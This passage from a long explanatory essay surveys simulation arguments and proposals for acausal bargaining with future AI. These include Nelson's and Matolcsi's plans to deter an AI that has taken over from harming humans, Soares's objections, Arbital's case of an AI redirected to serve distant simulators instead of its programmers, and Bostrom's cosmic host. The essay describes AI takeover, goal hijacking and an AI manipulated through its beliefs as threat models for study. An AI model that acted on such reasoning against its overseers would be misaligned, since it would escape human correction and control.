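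One commenter replied that most of what strangers need to know about a species may follow from its biology. Those strangers could then use their computing power to simulate evolution and skip the hinge. But the commenter added that a technological society's history may be so hard to predict that simulating it is the only way to learn how its values settle, or how often such a species succeeds. Another objection was that periods like ours are awful to live through, so civilisations that bargained well would agree to simulate as few of them as possible.

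ECL creates a separate difficulty for Ngo's answer. If simulators follow our history far enough to see whether our descendants cooperate, their own choice no longer gives them evidence about what our descendants decide. They would have to stop watching after our values had settled but before our descendants decided.

Other commenters doubted that there was anything to explain, since somebody has to live at the hinge. Hardly anyone becomes world chess champion, but the champion shouldn't conclude that his title is an illusion. One commenter imagined a person who is reborn in every generation. Like somebody who keeps playing a lottery until she wins, she lives 10,000 lives in the Stone Age and one at the hinge, and she wonders why her time is so special only when she is living at the hinge.

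This explains why someone has experiences like ours, but we can't infer from it whether those experiences are real. If simulators run 100 million copies of the hinge, the reborn woman has 100 million extra lives in which she wonders about the same thing, and she can't tell which life she is in.

### Help that counts in every copy

MacAskill thought we had very little idea what to do if we live in a simulation, but Tomasik suggests helping those around us. His argument doesn't assume that we probably live in a simulation, and he aims it at people who think the far future matters so much that short-term help hardly counts.

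Tomasik proposes replacing lawns with gravel, so that fewer insects live and suffer there, as an example of short-term help. An example of work on the far future is persuading people that it is wrong to run detailed simulations of ecosystems. Suppose there are *N* short-lived simulated copies of our period for each real one, and that everybody makes the same choice as their counterparts. Short-term help does *S* units of good in the real period and in each copy, or (*N* + 1)*S* in total. Work on the far future does *L* units, but only in the real period, because the simulations end too soon. Short-term help is therefore better once *N* + 1 exceeds *L*/*S*. If *L* is a million times *S*, work on the far future is still better with a thousand copies, but short-term help is better with two million.

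An evidential or logical decision theorist can reason this way because she counts what her counterparts do. A causal decision theorist counts only what she herself causes, but she can't tell which copy she is in. Her chance of being in the original is 1/(*N* + 1), so work on the far future is worth *L*/(*N* + 1) to her, while short-term help is worth *S*. She therefore switches from far-future work to short-term help at the same point as the evidential theorist. In one of Tomasik's illustrations, with three simulated Earths and one real one, the causal theorist divides the value of far-future work by four, while the evidential theorist multiplies the value of short-term help by four.

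The theorists disagree when they are unsure whether the simulations exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that our period has a billion simulated copies and a 99% chance that it has none, and that *L* is again a million times *S*. The table shows how much good each theorist expects to do, with *S* set at 1.

| | Short-term help | Work on the far future |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theorist | 1 | 990,000 |
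| Evidential or logical decision theorist | 10 million | 1 million |

The causal theorist is 99% sure that she is real, so she works on the far future. The other two choose short-term help because, if the simulations do exist, which is unlikely, that help counts a billion times.

Even this disagreement depends on how the causal theorist sets her probabilities. If she gives more weight to theories that contain more people in her position, her chance of being real falls to about one in 10 million, and she prefers short-term help by the same factor of ten as the others.

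To see which choice is better in practice, we need an estimate of how many copies there are. Tomasik uses these rough figures.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How much more a unit of experience matters in the far future, where it may be more intense and easier to control | 10,000 times |
| Discount because the far future is harder to influence | 1/1,000 |
| Share of future computation that simulates planets at our stage | 1/1,000,000 |

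Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives an estimate that work on the far future is 10 million (10^7) times better than short-term help. Without simulations, the advantage would be 10^31 if the far future contains 10^30 times as much experience as the near term. On these figures, there are about 10^24 simulated copies of our period for each original, which cuts the advantage to 10^7.

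A larger future wouldn't restore the difference, because it would also contain more simulations. More simulations wouldn't reverse the result either. Even if simulators spent all their computing power on planets like ours, far-future work would still be ten times better, given the first two estimates. Short-term help would be better only if the far future were much harder to influence. If the discount were one in 100 billion instead of one in 1,000, short-term help would be ten times better.

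Tomasik attributes a factor of about ten in his discount to the difficulty of telling whether an action will do good or harm in the far future, and a factor of a hundred to the possibility that later generations will undo our work. He thinks people trying to prevent extinction might not need to discount as much, because the effects of preventing it are less likely to fade over time.

Short-term help may also achieve less in a simulation than it appears to. If gravel lawns leave 10% fewer animals to simulate, and the simulators use the spare computing power to run 10% more simulations, almost as many animals will suffer as before. Some people doubt that a copy of an experience adds anything to the original. Tomasik rejects this partly because, in an infinite universe, every possible experience probably happens somewhere, so if copies didn't count, nothing we did for anyone would matter.

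### What can we know about the simulators?

These calculations assume that we can estimate how many simulations exist. Thomas points out that if we live in a simulation, we have never seen the world where it is running. We may be unable to learn anything about that world's computers from our own, so it is hard to see what could convince us that simulated people outnumber real ones.

Thomas avoids this difficulty by first assuming that we live in the real world, where what we know about computers is informative. Suppose that, on this assumption, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is then 10, and Thomas proves that the odds that we live in a simulation are at least 10 to 1.

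To see why, we can divide the probability that we are real into ten equal parts, with nine for worlds without simulations and one for a world with them. In the world with simulations, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as real, so the probability that we are simulated is 100 parts. Thomas's argument can therefore persuade even someone who considers simulations unlikely. If, given that we are real, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for each real one, the odds that we are simulated are at least 1,000 to 1.

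Carlsmith objected to an earlier version of this argument. He agrees that few people in a world full of simulations are real, but thinks this should make us doubt that we are both real and going to create simulations. We could do that by treating the 10% as the overall chance that simulations exist, instead of the chance that they exist if we are real.

| What the 10% means | No simulations | Simulations exist and we are real | We live in a simulation |
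|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of simulations if we are real | 8.2% | 0.9% | 90.9% |
| Overall chance of simulations | 90% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

Both rows are consistent with Thomas's proof. In the second row, the chance that simulations exist if we are real is only about 0.1%, so the expected ratio is low. We can use the proof to check which beliefs are compatible, but we still have to decide which to give up.

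Ordinary forecasts seem to favour the first row, because people who extrapolate from our computers assume our world is what it appears to be. Saad gives a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century, and a 60% chance that people will then deliberately run thousands of them. Together, these imply a 36% chance that people will do so, although the simulations needn't resemble the twenty-first century. To move to the second row, we would have to become far less confident in such forecasts without finding a flaw in the technical evidence.

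Another problem Thomas identifies is deciding who counts as being like us. Our universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators could save effort by making a small world that only looks old and empty, so there may be few simulated people if we count only those whose worlds really are old and empty. But if we count everyone whose world merely looks that way, we may be ignoring evidence that we are real. Thomas is inclined to think we can rely only on appearances, but admits he has no compelling argument for this.

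He also rejects the common idea that finding a laboratory full of simulations would show that we probably live in one. Suppose people in the real world create 100 simulated worlds, and the people in each of those create 100 more, which contain no simulations. Only 101 of the 10,101 worlds then contain simulations, and one of those 101 is real. If we are equally likely to live in any of the 10,101 worlds, finding the laboratory raises our chance of living in the real world from one in 10,101 to one in 101. If we know only that the laboratory's computers *seem* to be simulating people, it is unclear whether the discovery raises or lowers that chance.

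### Bookshelves and squid

Carlsmith thinks the usual way of stating Bostrom's argument is mistaken. We base our picture of the world on what we see around us, which in his case includes a shelf of particular books. Future historians won't know which books he owned, so none of their simulations will contain that exact shelf. On his own picture of the world, then, he can't be living in one of those simulations.

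Pointing at a bookshelf seems like cheating, but Carlsmith compares it with a case where similar reasoning looks better. Suppose a government will only ever allow simulations of squid people. A human who believes this seems to have a good reason to deny that she is in one.

On the other hand, imagine a scanner that makes nine copies of a woman's experiences, perfect except for the random specks of light in her vision. It would be silly for her to feel sure she was the original because of one particular speck. Carlsmith thinks we should treat the books, the squid and the specks alike.

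He therefore prefers to ask how likely each arrangement of the world was before we had seen anything. If there is one real Earth and nine simulated ones, and a certain bookshelf will appear on only one of the ten, its owner has a 10% chance of living on the real Earth, because nothing about the books makes them more likely to appear there. The squid case is similar. Before looking, we would have had little reason to expect humans to simulate squid rather than some other animal to simulate humans and mislead them about it.

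This version doesn't depend on what is on anyone's shelf, but it resembles Pascal's mugging. Suppose science gives us overwhelming evidence that nobody can ever run a simulation. We can still imagine a civilisation, under different physical laws, that runs a trillion simulations of worlds with exactly this evidence. Even if we start out thinking this a billion times less likely, we end up 1,000 times more confident that we live in one of those simulations than that the world is as it seems. We could avoid this by assigning a much lower prior to worlds with huge numbers of observers, but then we would be choosing the prior to get the answer we wanted. Carlsmith remains wary of the whole argument, although he thinks a strange conclusion is no reason to ignore it.

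### Would anybody dare to run one?

Harris accepts that simulated people could be conscious, but argues that advanced civilisations would be afraid to create them. If people in a simulation build simulations of their own, the original computer has to run those as well, and the people inside them may build more. No finite computer can support this for ever. So if a civilisation that can't rule out being simulated builds its own simulations, it risks overloading the computer it depends on, or alarming whoever controls that computer into switching it off.

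One might reply that advanced civilisations might be reckless, as people are about climate change and nuclear weapons. Harris answers that countries struggle with those dangers partly because each gains by leaving the sacrifice to others, whereas a civilisation has its own reasons not to run simulations, whatever anyone else does. Civilisations that survive long enough to have the technology are also probably good at avoiding disasters.

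This argument works better against simulations of a civilisation's entire history than against the short-lived ones Tomasik has in mind. Simulators could end each simulation before its inhabitants learned to build their own, which would prevent the endless nesting. They would still have to worry about how their own simulators, if they had any, might react. But Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, conservatively estimates that one computer could simulate all of human history a million times a second, so simulating a single century might use very little computing power.

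Fear would also have to stop nearly every civilisation from running simulations. If one civilisation in a million took the risk and ran a billion simulations, there would still be 1,000 simulated histories for each real one. Harris concludes only that it is premature to consider it fairly likely that we live in a simulation.

Acting on this fear may also remove the reason for it. As Harris describes Greene's version of the problem, the more willing we are to run simulations, the more reason we have to think that others like us ran them first and that we live in one, which makes running them look dangerous. But if we refuse, we have reason to think that others refused too and that we are real, in which case running simulations would have been safe. This is a problem for a causal decision theorist because the more certain she is that she will take either option, the worse that option looks.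 An evidential decision theorist can compare running simulations and probably being in danger with refusing and probably being safe, so she has a stable reason to refuse unless the simulations are worth the risk.

Carlsmith suggests that people who still think they may be living in a simulation of the hinge of history act as they would want someone at the real hinge to act. If they are real, they may be able to do an unusual amount of good, and if they are simulated, their choice may still be evidence of what the real people choose.

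## Could people today bargain with a future AI?

An AI that had just taken over the world might wonder whether it was living in an ancestor simulation. Several writers have proposed using this doubt to protect people. Whoever succeeds in building a friendly superintelligence could later simulate AIs that escape human control, and reward those that spare the simulated humans. A real AI that expected this might spare real humans in case it was in one of these simulations.

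### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson proposed a version of this in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He imagined that in 2040 people will build either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and which would turn the whole Earth into a computer to do it. Someone in 2007 publicly promises that if the friendly AI is built, she will ask it in 2050 to recreate the rogue one, with everything it would have believed and observed. She will let the copy finish the calculation if it finds a harmless way to do so, but will switch it off before it finishes if it tries to destroy humanity. A real rogue AI that had read her promise couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy.

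Nelson later noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case with people. Dr. Evil is about to attack the Earth when its defenders tell him that they have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil, who can't tell which of the two he is, should surrender too. According to Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this.

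A small suspicion that it is in a simulation might be enough to deter an AI from ignoring people's interests. In another post on the blog, Nelson supposed that an AI gets a payoff of 1 for taking over the world and ignoring people's interests, and 0.999 for taking over but leaving people reasonable freedom. If simulated AIs get nothing for ignoring people's interests, the AI should leave people their freedom once it thinks there is more than a one-in-1,000 chance that it is in a simulation.

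Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he pointed out that people don't change how they live when they hear simulation arguments, and that an AI might ignore the arguments too. It might see the promise as coercion and retaliate. The people who made the promise might also lose interest in keeping it once they were safe.

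Bostrom discussed a similar idea, "anthropic capture", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum defines this as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

### One planet for ten

The most detailed proposal is in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). If humanity builds a superintelligence that shares human goals, and then settles much of the universe, Matolcsi wants our descendants to spend a small share of their resources simulating civilisations that are about to build AI. The simulations must fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over a planet. If that proved impossible, our descendants could instead let life evolve on real planets and watch.

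To earn the reward, a simulated AI must stop anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave its humans unharmed. It must also change its own code to ensure that neither it nor its successors will ever harm them, and that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it tries to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets. An AI that harms its humans, or tests its world first, gets at most a computer to run on.

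Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible. If its world is real, sparing the humans costs it one planet. If it is in one of these simulations, sparing them earns it ten. Let *q* be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. Sparing the humans is then the better choice if

10*q* > 1 − *q*,

which is true when *q* is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%. The AI may later conquer so much space that it no longer believes anyone would bother to simulate it all. By then it has already changed its code, so the humans stay safe.

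Worlds where people succeed with AI give up planets to save people in worlds where they fail, which Matolcsi considers a form of acausal trade. Despite the title, nobody tricks the AI. Suppose that 1% of civilisations like ours succeed, so there are 99 failures for each success. If each success runs ten simulations, an AI that has just taken over has a 10 in 109 chance of being in one, or 9.2%, which is barely enough for the trade to work. Each success gives away 100 planets, and people survive on 99 planets elsewhere.

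It could instead run 100 simulations and offer one planet in each. An AI that values every planet equally would find this just as attractive, so several commenters concluded that only the total number of planets offered matters, not the number of simulations. Matolcsi agrees about such AIs, but he thinks others might, like people, respond more to a high chance of being in a simulation than to a small chance of an enormous prize.

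### How rare is success?

Nate Soares, who wrote *Functional Decision Theory* with Yudkowsky, had already argued that decision theory gives an AI no general reason to be kind to us. He accepts that a trade like Matolcsi's is possible in principle, but doubts that the successful civilisations would have enough resources for it.

How much they can offer depends on how often civilisations succeed, and we can infer little about that from our uncertainty. Soares points out that we might think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that the speed of light can be exceeded, without thinking that one photon in a billion exceeds it. Likewise, we might give humanity a 20% chance of success while believing that either nearly all worlds like ours succeed or nearly all fail.

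He puts this in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Suppose our world will fail, and would have succeeded only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone the right way. Success then happens in one of every 2^75 branches, or about 2.6 × 10^-23 of them. The table shows how much each successful branch would have to give up to save one planet for every failed branch.

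| Share of civilisations that succeed | Planets each must give away |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| One in a million | about 1 million |
| One in 2^75 | about 4 × 10^22 |

Soares thinks the survivors in the last row would struggle to buy the losers even one star if they gave up all their matter.

Matolcsi believes that success is much more common than that. He also argues that the bargain depends on how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, because even one that took a different course 200 years ago could honour it.

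Soares replies that this involves a trade-off. If two worlds split only a few years before an AI takes over one of them, the survivors are almost the same people as the victims and have a strong reason to care about them, but very few such worlds succeed. Worlds that split off long ago may succeed more often, but their people have many more failed worlds to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Matolcsi answers that there are also more successful worlds to share the burden, so only the ratio of successes to failures matters.

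He and another commenter also asked how Soares could work on AI safety while believing the outcome was so nearly settled. If a few chance events decades ago determined whether a useful researcher was born, and that researcher changes the risk by even one in 10 billion, then 75 chance events should make far more than a one-in-2^75 difference. Soares replied that it makes sense to work on a problem whose outcome is already determined if you don't know what the outcome is. He added that 75 chance events very probably could save us if they began 50 years ago, because different people would be born. He had chosen 75 as the point where the survivors could no longer buy a star, not as an estimate of our chances.

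The deal could fail long before that point, because an AI that spares humans may lose more than one planet. If it can't turn the whole Earth into factories, it may start expanding into space later. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are expanding towards us, the loss might be as much as one part in 100 million.

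To cover that larger loss at the same ten-to-one rate, the simulators would have to offer one part in 10 million of their resources. If 1% of civilisations succeed, each successful one would have to give away about a millionth of what it owns, which it could easily do. But if only one in a billion succeeds, each would have to give away ten times what it owns.

### Which AIs should they simulate?

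Soares also doubts that the survivors could tell which AIs to reward. One failed world might produce an AI that wants paperclips, and another might produce one that wants giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that the simulators can create many AIs in roughly the way that civilisations like ours would, see what each one wants, and reward it with that, so they don't need to guess what a particular AI wants. A real paperclip-maker can't tell that it isn't one of the simulated AIs, so it has a reason to spare its humans even if every AI that gets rewarded wants something else.

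Soares's deeper objection is that the simulators would mostly simulate histories that never happened. He compares this to a box of gas that began compressed in one corner. It is easy to think of a plausible arrangement of the particles today, but much harder to find one that could have come from that corner.

Suppose 1,000 histories seem equally plausible to the simulators, only ten really happen, and the simulators run 20 of the 1,000, chosen at random. If a young AI can tell that its history is one of the ten, then that history occurs once in reality and an average of 0.02 times in simulation. The AI has about a 2% chance of being in a simulation, and should refuse the deal. If it knows no more than the simulators about which histories are real, it should compare ten real AIs with 20 simulated ones. Its chance of being in a simulation is then two thirds, and it should accept.

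Matolcsi thinks a young AI would be at least as ignorant as a civilisation of superintelligences. Soares thinks an AI that sees an orderly world with a simple explanation can be confident that it is real. They argued at length without agreeing, and each offered to stake $100 on the verdict of a panel of judges. Matolcsi's answer seems stronger if the AI judges its situation only by counting real and simulated AIs, but Soares may be right if the AI strongly favours the simplest explanation of what it sees.

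### Would the survivors pay?

Even if our descendants could save people in other worlds, they might prefer to use the planets for themselves. Soares guesses that one big universe gives people more than twice as much fun as two small ones, because they can enjoy it together. Matolcsi replies that the plan doesn't need everyone's support. Many people today would gladly give up a few distant planets to save an Earth full of people, and a small minority of them could provide enough resources to run the simulations.

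He worried that he might change his mind. After a million years of safety, he might think it absurd to give up ten good planets to save one in another world. So he wanted to commit himself while he was still afraid for his friends.

One commenter replied that nothing we do today can bind our future selves, and compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well honour such a vow if it cost only one part in 100 million of the fortune. The commenter answered that future people might value each additional planet as much as the first, so even this small share would seem like a serious loss. Keeping the promise would be like handing over the $100 in counterfactual mugging after losing the coin toss.

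The AI doesn't have to be sure that successful civilisations will keep their promise. Suppose there would be two simulations for every real takeover if all of them kept it. The AI's chance of being in a simulation would then be two thirds. If only half kept it, the chance would be one half, and it would fall to 1/11 only if one in 20 did.

People alive today can give an AI evidence, though they can't give it any planets. Matolcsi wrote his post partly so that an AI might read it and conclude that civilisations like ours tend to make such promises. People today can also make success more likely. If similar efforts everywhere raised the share of civilisations that succeed from 1% to 2%, each successful civilisation would have to give 49 planets instead of 99. So if we do live at a hinge of history, our influence over how AI turns out is also a source of bargaining power, though our descendants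 would be the ones to use it.

### Who else might bid?

An AI that had taken over its universe could also run simulations and reward young AIs in them for ignoring humans, which would make a real young AI less inclined to spare us. Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid it, because the rewards take more resources than the simulations. An AI that values all planets equally won't give up more than one planet to get one back, but people who care about the inhabitants of Earth might give up ten to save them.

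Soares expects more competition from other failed worlds. For example, an AI elsewhere might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip-maker here turns one planet into staples. He also thinks an AI might store records of human minds and sell them to aliens it meets. Some aliens might treat those minds kindly, but others might buy them for reasons of their own. He considers such a sale more likely than a rescue by our own descendants, but still thinks "the AI kills us all" is a fair summary of what to expect.

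### What the deal would buy

Matolcsi would give the full ten planets to an AI that leaves everyone alone, minus a share for any people it kills while taking over. He would give two planets to an AI that permanently leaves at least some humans alive and free, or that kills everyone but keeps copies of their minds running in a virtual world. He would add up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants don't object to.

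These rewards wouldn't make a takeover safe. A simulated AI would lose about five planets by killing half of humanity. But if the AI is in the real world and racing against rivals, a one-in-a-million better chance of winning just one galaxy of 100 billion stars gains it 100,000 stars on average. Matolcsi therefore thinks an AI might still use weapons of mass destruction if that were the quickest way to win.

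People would also keep only the Earth, while the AI took everything else within reach. To a total utilitarian, this is a bad deal even when it works, because the successful civilisations give away more planets than the failed ones keep. Matolcsi supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, but he still wants people to prevent takeovers in the ordinary way. Some AIs might also want to use ten planets in ways that no decent civilisation could agree to support.

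### Offers instead of threats

Under Nelson's promise, the promiser would punish a copy that misbehaved by switching it off. Matolcsi rejects threats, mainly because he thinks it is wrong to control another agent by attacking what it values. He adds that a smart AI might refuse to give in to them. An AI that turns down his offer would normally still get a computer to run on, and he wants every AI the simulators create to end up glad it exists.

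Threats are harder to avoid when an AI cares only about its own survival, because it has no use for planets. Matolcsi would offer such an AI different chances of survival. He would also ask it for more, because it loses little by handing the world to a successor that serves humanity and protects the old AI. The table applies to an AI that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated.

| What the AI does | Survives if real | Survives if simulated | Overall |
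|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over to a successor that protects it | Nearly 100% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Keeps power but spares the humans | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Harms the humans | 100% | At most 25% | At most 62.5% |

An AI that has just taken over might well see this as a threat. If nobody ran simulations, it could harm the humans and be certain to survive, but the simulators have reduced its chance of survival to 62.5% or less. Matolcsi replies that the simulated AIs wouldn't exist without the simulators, so even a 25% chance of survival is a gain for them. Whether this is a threat depends on whether we compare the AI's position with a world in which it is certainly real or with one in which it might never have existed.

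The AI could also respond by conquering the universe, then simulating its own early life many times and letting every copy survive. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy.

### When strangers simulate our AI

Minds that don't care about our welfare could use the same method. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* considers what might happen if a distant superintelligence simulated many copies of an AI that people had built on Earth.

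Suppose we design an AI to do whatever its programmers really want, and it identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it believes that a distant superintelligence is simulating a million copies of it, and that only one copy is on Earth, it may conclude that the superintelligence is almost certainly causing its keystrokes. It might then start to serve that superintelligence. The AI on Earth would have received no signal from the superintelligence, so the harm would come entirely from its own reasoning.

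This could happen only to an AI that reasons about what causes its sensory data, and whose goals can change with its conclusions. The AI must also expect distant superintelligences to use logical decision theory and to care about what happens here. A superintelligence would prefer that the AI believe in the simulations without any being run, just as Roko's AI would prefer people to imagine a punishment. But simulating a young AI would take few resources compared with the control the superintelligence might gain over our part of the universe.

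Arbital recommends trying to keep most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. It also suggests giving an AI a check that doesn't depend on its beliefs about the world, such as a physical switch that people can press.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described the problem earlier, replied that it seems futile to try to stop sophisticated AIs from considering something that humans can imagine. He was more hopeful about ordinary safeguards. If an AI makes only a few mistakes because it thinks it is in a simulation, people can correct them, provided that a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. He would regard thousands of such mistakes as a failure to learn, because an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that its world would turn out to be simulated should stop predicting it.

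Yudkowsky answered that the AI might be right to think it is probably in a simulation. If a superintelligence does run a million copies, nearly every AI in that position is in a simulation, so a method that removes only false beliefs wouldn't help the one on Earth.

Christiano has made a related argument about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction. It uses every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some short programs describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. If those beings realised that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions, they could produce correct predictions for a long time and then a false one when it would benefit them. If the true explanation of the data took 1,000 bits to describe and theirs took 990,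 theirs would get 1,024 times as much weight. Some people therefore call the universal prior malign.

It isn't clear that their explanation would be shorter. To describe a simulation, a program has to describe a universe and then locate the simulation inside it. A commenter raised this point against Matolcsi, who replied that it needn't take more bits to locate a computer on a distant planet than to locate the Earth. A difference of a few bits can change the AI's decision. In Nelson's example, where the AI needs only a one-in-1,000 chance of being in a simulation, it will spare people if the simulation explanation is at most about ten bits longer than the real-world one.

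Christiano notes that the universal prior also includes simple predictors that reject the simulation argument, so it would never assign a probability extremely close to 1 to being in a simulation. Since nobody can compute the universal prior, his argument applies to real AIs only if they reason in a similar way.

Matolcsi hopes that an AI will read about his simulations and take them seriously, while the Arbital page advises against letting an AI think about such things. Ignoring simulators protects an AI with good goals from manipulation, but it also removes the reason for an AI with bad goals to spare us. People would have to decide which kind of reasoning to encourage before they knew whether their AI's goals were good.

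An AI that gives in to simulators might lose everything to them. Matolcsi accepts this, but thinks our descendants may be the first simulators the AI considers. In that case, it would already have promised to spare the Earth.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom also thinks that powerful distant minds may care what we do with AI, but he draws a more deferential conclusion. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) calls whatever beings have the dominant preferences and agreements at the largest scale the "cosmic host". They might be simulators, alien superintelligences, civilisations that span galaxies, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because we may be in a simulation and because an infinite universe or multiverse would contain many advanced civilisations.

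The host might influence places it can't reach. Its members could decide what to do in their own regions based on how they expect people elsewhere to act, and those people might take this into account. Bostrom thinks such relationships could support cosmic norms, which are rules that most powerful civilisations follow. Critch similarly expects norms to develop among civilisations that reason about one another. Bostrom allows that the host's members might instead be in conflict or have nothing in common.

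If there are such norms, Bostrom argues, we have both selfish and moral reasons to respect them. He compares us to a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with several people who all want the window open. The traveller may be strong enough to keep it shut, but ought to let them open it. We are also newcomers who know very little, so we have no good reason to think our moral views are more reliable than the host's. He therefore wants people to build a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates widely and doesn't insist on human values regardless of the consequences.

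This humility extends to fairness. We might think every person, or every civilisation, should have an equal say in how the universe develops, but other members of the host might give more weight to older or more powerful civilisations. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't simply choose the rule we like best and insist on it.

Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, since a superintelligence could work out the cosmic norms and act on them much better than we can. The host may therefore dislike delays that make us less likely ever to build one. He worries more about a worldwide six-month ban than about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures, because support for a ban might grow until the ban became permanent.

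The host might also want us to succeed in giving AI the goals we intend. Most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values might be content with a modest share. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would be a worse neighbour. But if AIs that escape human control nearly always end up with the same goal and make up most of the host, the host might prefer us to fail.

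That example shows how little we can infer about what the host wants. Like an imagined threatener, the host has not told us. Bostrom recommends a general attitude of cooperation, which is much safer than guessing at specific commands, and people have other reasons to want a cooperative AI. His tentative case against long delays is riskier to act on. If there is no host, or if it has no preference about timing, people would have given up time they could have used to make AI safe and gained nothing.

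Bostrom considers leaving these questions to our descendants, who will know more and may be able to learn the host's views directly. He notes that this works only if they are willing to follow cosmic norms once they discover them. If their willingness depends on what kind of superintelligence people build first, the host may care a great deal about what people do now.

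## What has happened when people took these arguments seriously?

Matolcsi hopes an AI will one day take an argument about distant simulators seriously enough to act on it. When people have taken arguments about distant minds seriously, the best-documented results have been fear and bad publicity. Police also link six deaths to a small group whose alleged leader wrote about such fears, but the evidence connecting the fears to the deaths is weak.

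### The ban

Yudkowsky replied angrily to Roko's post, calling him an idiot. He deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from LessWrong. The ban lasted about five years. He said at the time that the post might give people nightmares, as Roko said the idea had already done to one person at the institute. He also said it might give a superintelligence a motive to carry out its threat against anyone who understood the idea well enough, although he doubted that any reader did.

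Yudkowsky later wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko. He had been shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky said he never believed Roko's version, but worried that some untried variant might survive the objections. Since reading about it could do nobody any good, he saw no reason to take even a small risk. Roko came to regret the ideas within months of posting them.

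Yudkowsky treated the post as a possible information hazard, which is knowledge that can harm the people who have it or help them harm others. He compared posting such ideas to what a man does in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", where he paints walls with an image that kills anyone who looks at it.

The ban made the post famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor wrote on RationalWiki that LessWrong had an idea so horrible that it "needs to be censored for our sanity", and that the site's users really believed this. Because of the ban, those users couldn't explain on LessWrong that most of them had rejected the argument, so RationalWiki was the main source on it for several years. By the end of 2014, the webcomic xkcd had mentioned the basilisk and Slate had called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

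### How many readers were frightened?

Slate described LessWrong's users as "freaked out", but the writers who said this, there and elsewhere, offered no evidence except the ban. Gwern, a prolific LessWrong contributor, reported that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously", and found it funny that critics who had never met such a person were so sure who these people were.

Gwern was giving an impression, and it might be too low, because the ban discouraged people from talking and the person with the nightmares asked Roko not to reveal their name. Still, frightened readers could have spoken up on other sites, and there is no sign that many did. The post probably upset a handful of people in 2010.

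The number of people badly frightened by the basilisk may be much larger now, because so many more have heard of it. Nobody has measured the figures, but suppose it badly frightened 1% of 2,000 early readers, who knew the background and could follow the argument. That would be 20 people. If it frightened only 0.1% of five million people who came across it later, that would be 5,000. Publicity could therefore do more harm than the original post, even if almost everyone laughs at the idea.

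### What helps people who are worried?

In a recent LessWrong discussion, someone worried about acausal extortion asked for a single clear reason to stop worrying, one more persuasive than the usual reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger. They already knew the standard answers and had a reply to most of them.

One person said that extortion works only if people choose to act on it. The questioner wondered whether people always have that choice. Another person repeated Yudkowsky's point that an AI would rather bluff than punish anyone, and added that someone who hadn't done serious mathematics on the subject couldn't tell whether it was bluffing. According to this person, someone once asked Soares whether that could push the chance of punishment below one in 10^24, and he answered, "Flatly: yes."

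The questioner asked why rough knowledge wouldn't be enough, since Yudkowsky had recommended cooperating with a paperclip-maker from another universe in a prisoner's dilemma. But even in that case, his theory requires each side to know how the other decides.

Much of the discussion was about which AI to fear, since rivals might make opposite demands. The questioner thought the familiar basilisk was still the most likely because so many people have heard of it. The questioner also compared the problem to chess, where we can't predict a very strong program's moves but can be fairly sure that it values a queen more than a pawn. The reply was that we have a good theory of chess and plenty of experience with it, but no such theory or experience of bargaining among superintelligences. This seems right, since we know a queen's value from knowing the rules.

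These replies helped a little. The questioner took some comfort from the uncertainty about what an AI would want, but thought that even a 1% chance of torture was worth preventing. They found Critch's idea that civilisations would develop norms against extortion the most reasonable answer. Appeals to common sense helped less, because common sense never had to deal with superintelligences.

Arguments about probability are unlikely to end a worry like this, because each one leaves some chance of disaster and the imagined punishment is enormous. A more promising reply was that giving in to the most aggressive extorter gives others a reason to make threats too, so it is safest not to act on any threat. The questioner agreed that some AIs would have reason to punish people who gave in. This argument still depends on some guesses about AIs, but a worried person can follow it by carrying on as before.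 Someone who keeps needing new reassurance may get more help from a doctor or therapist than from a better argument.

### The Zizians

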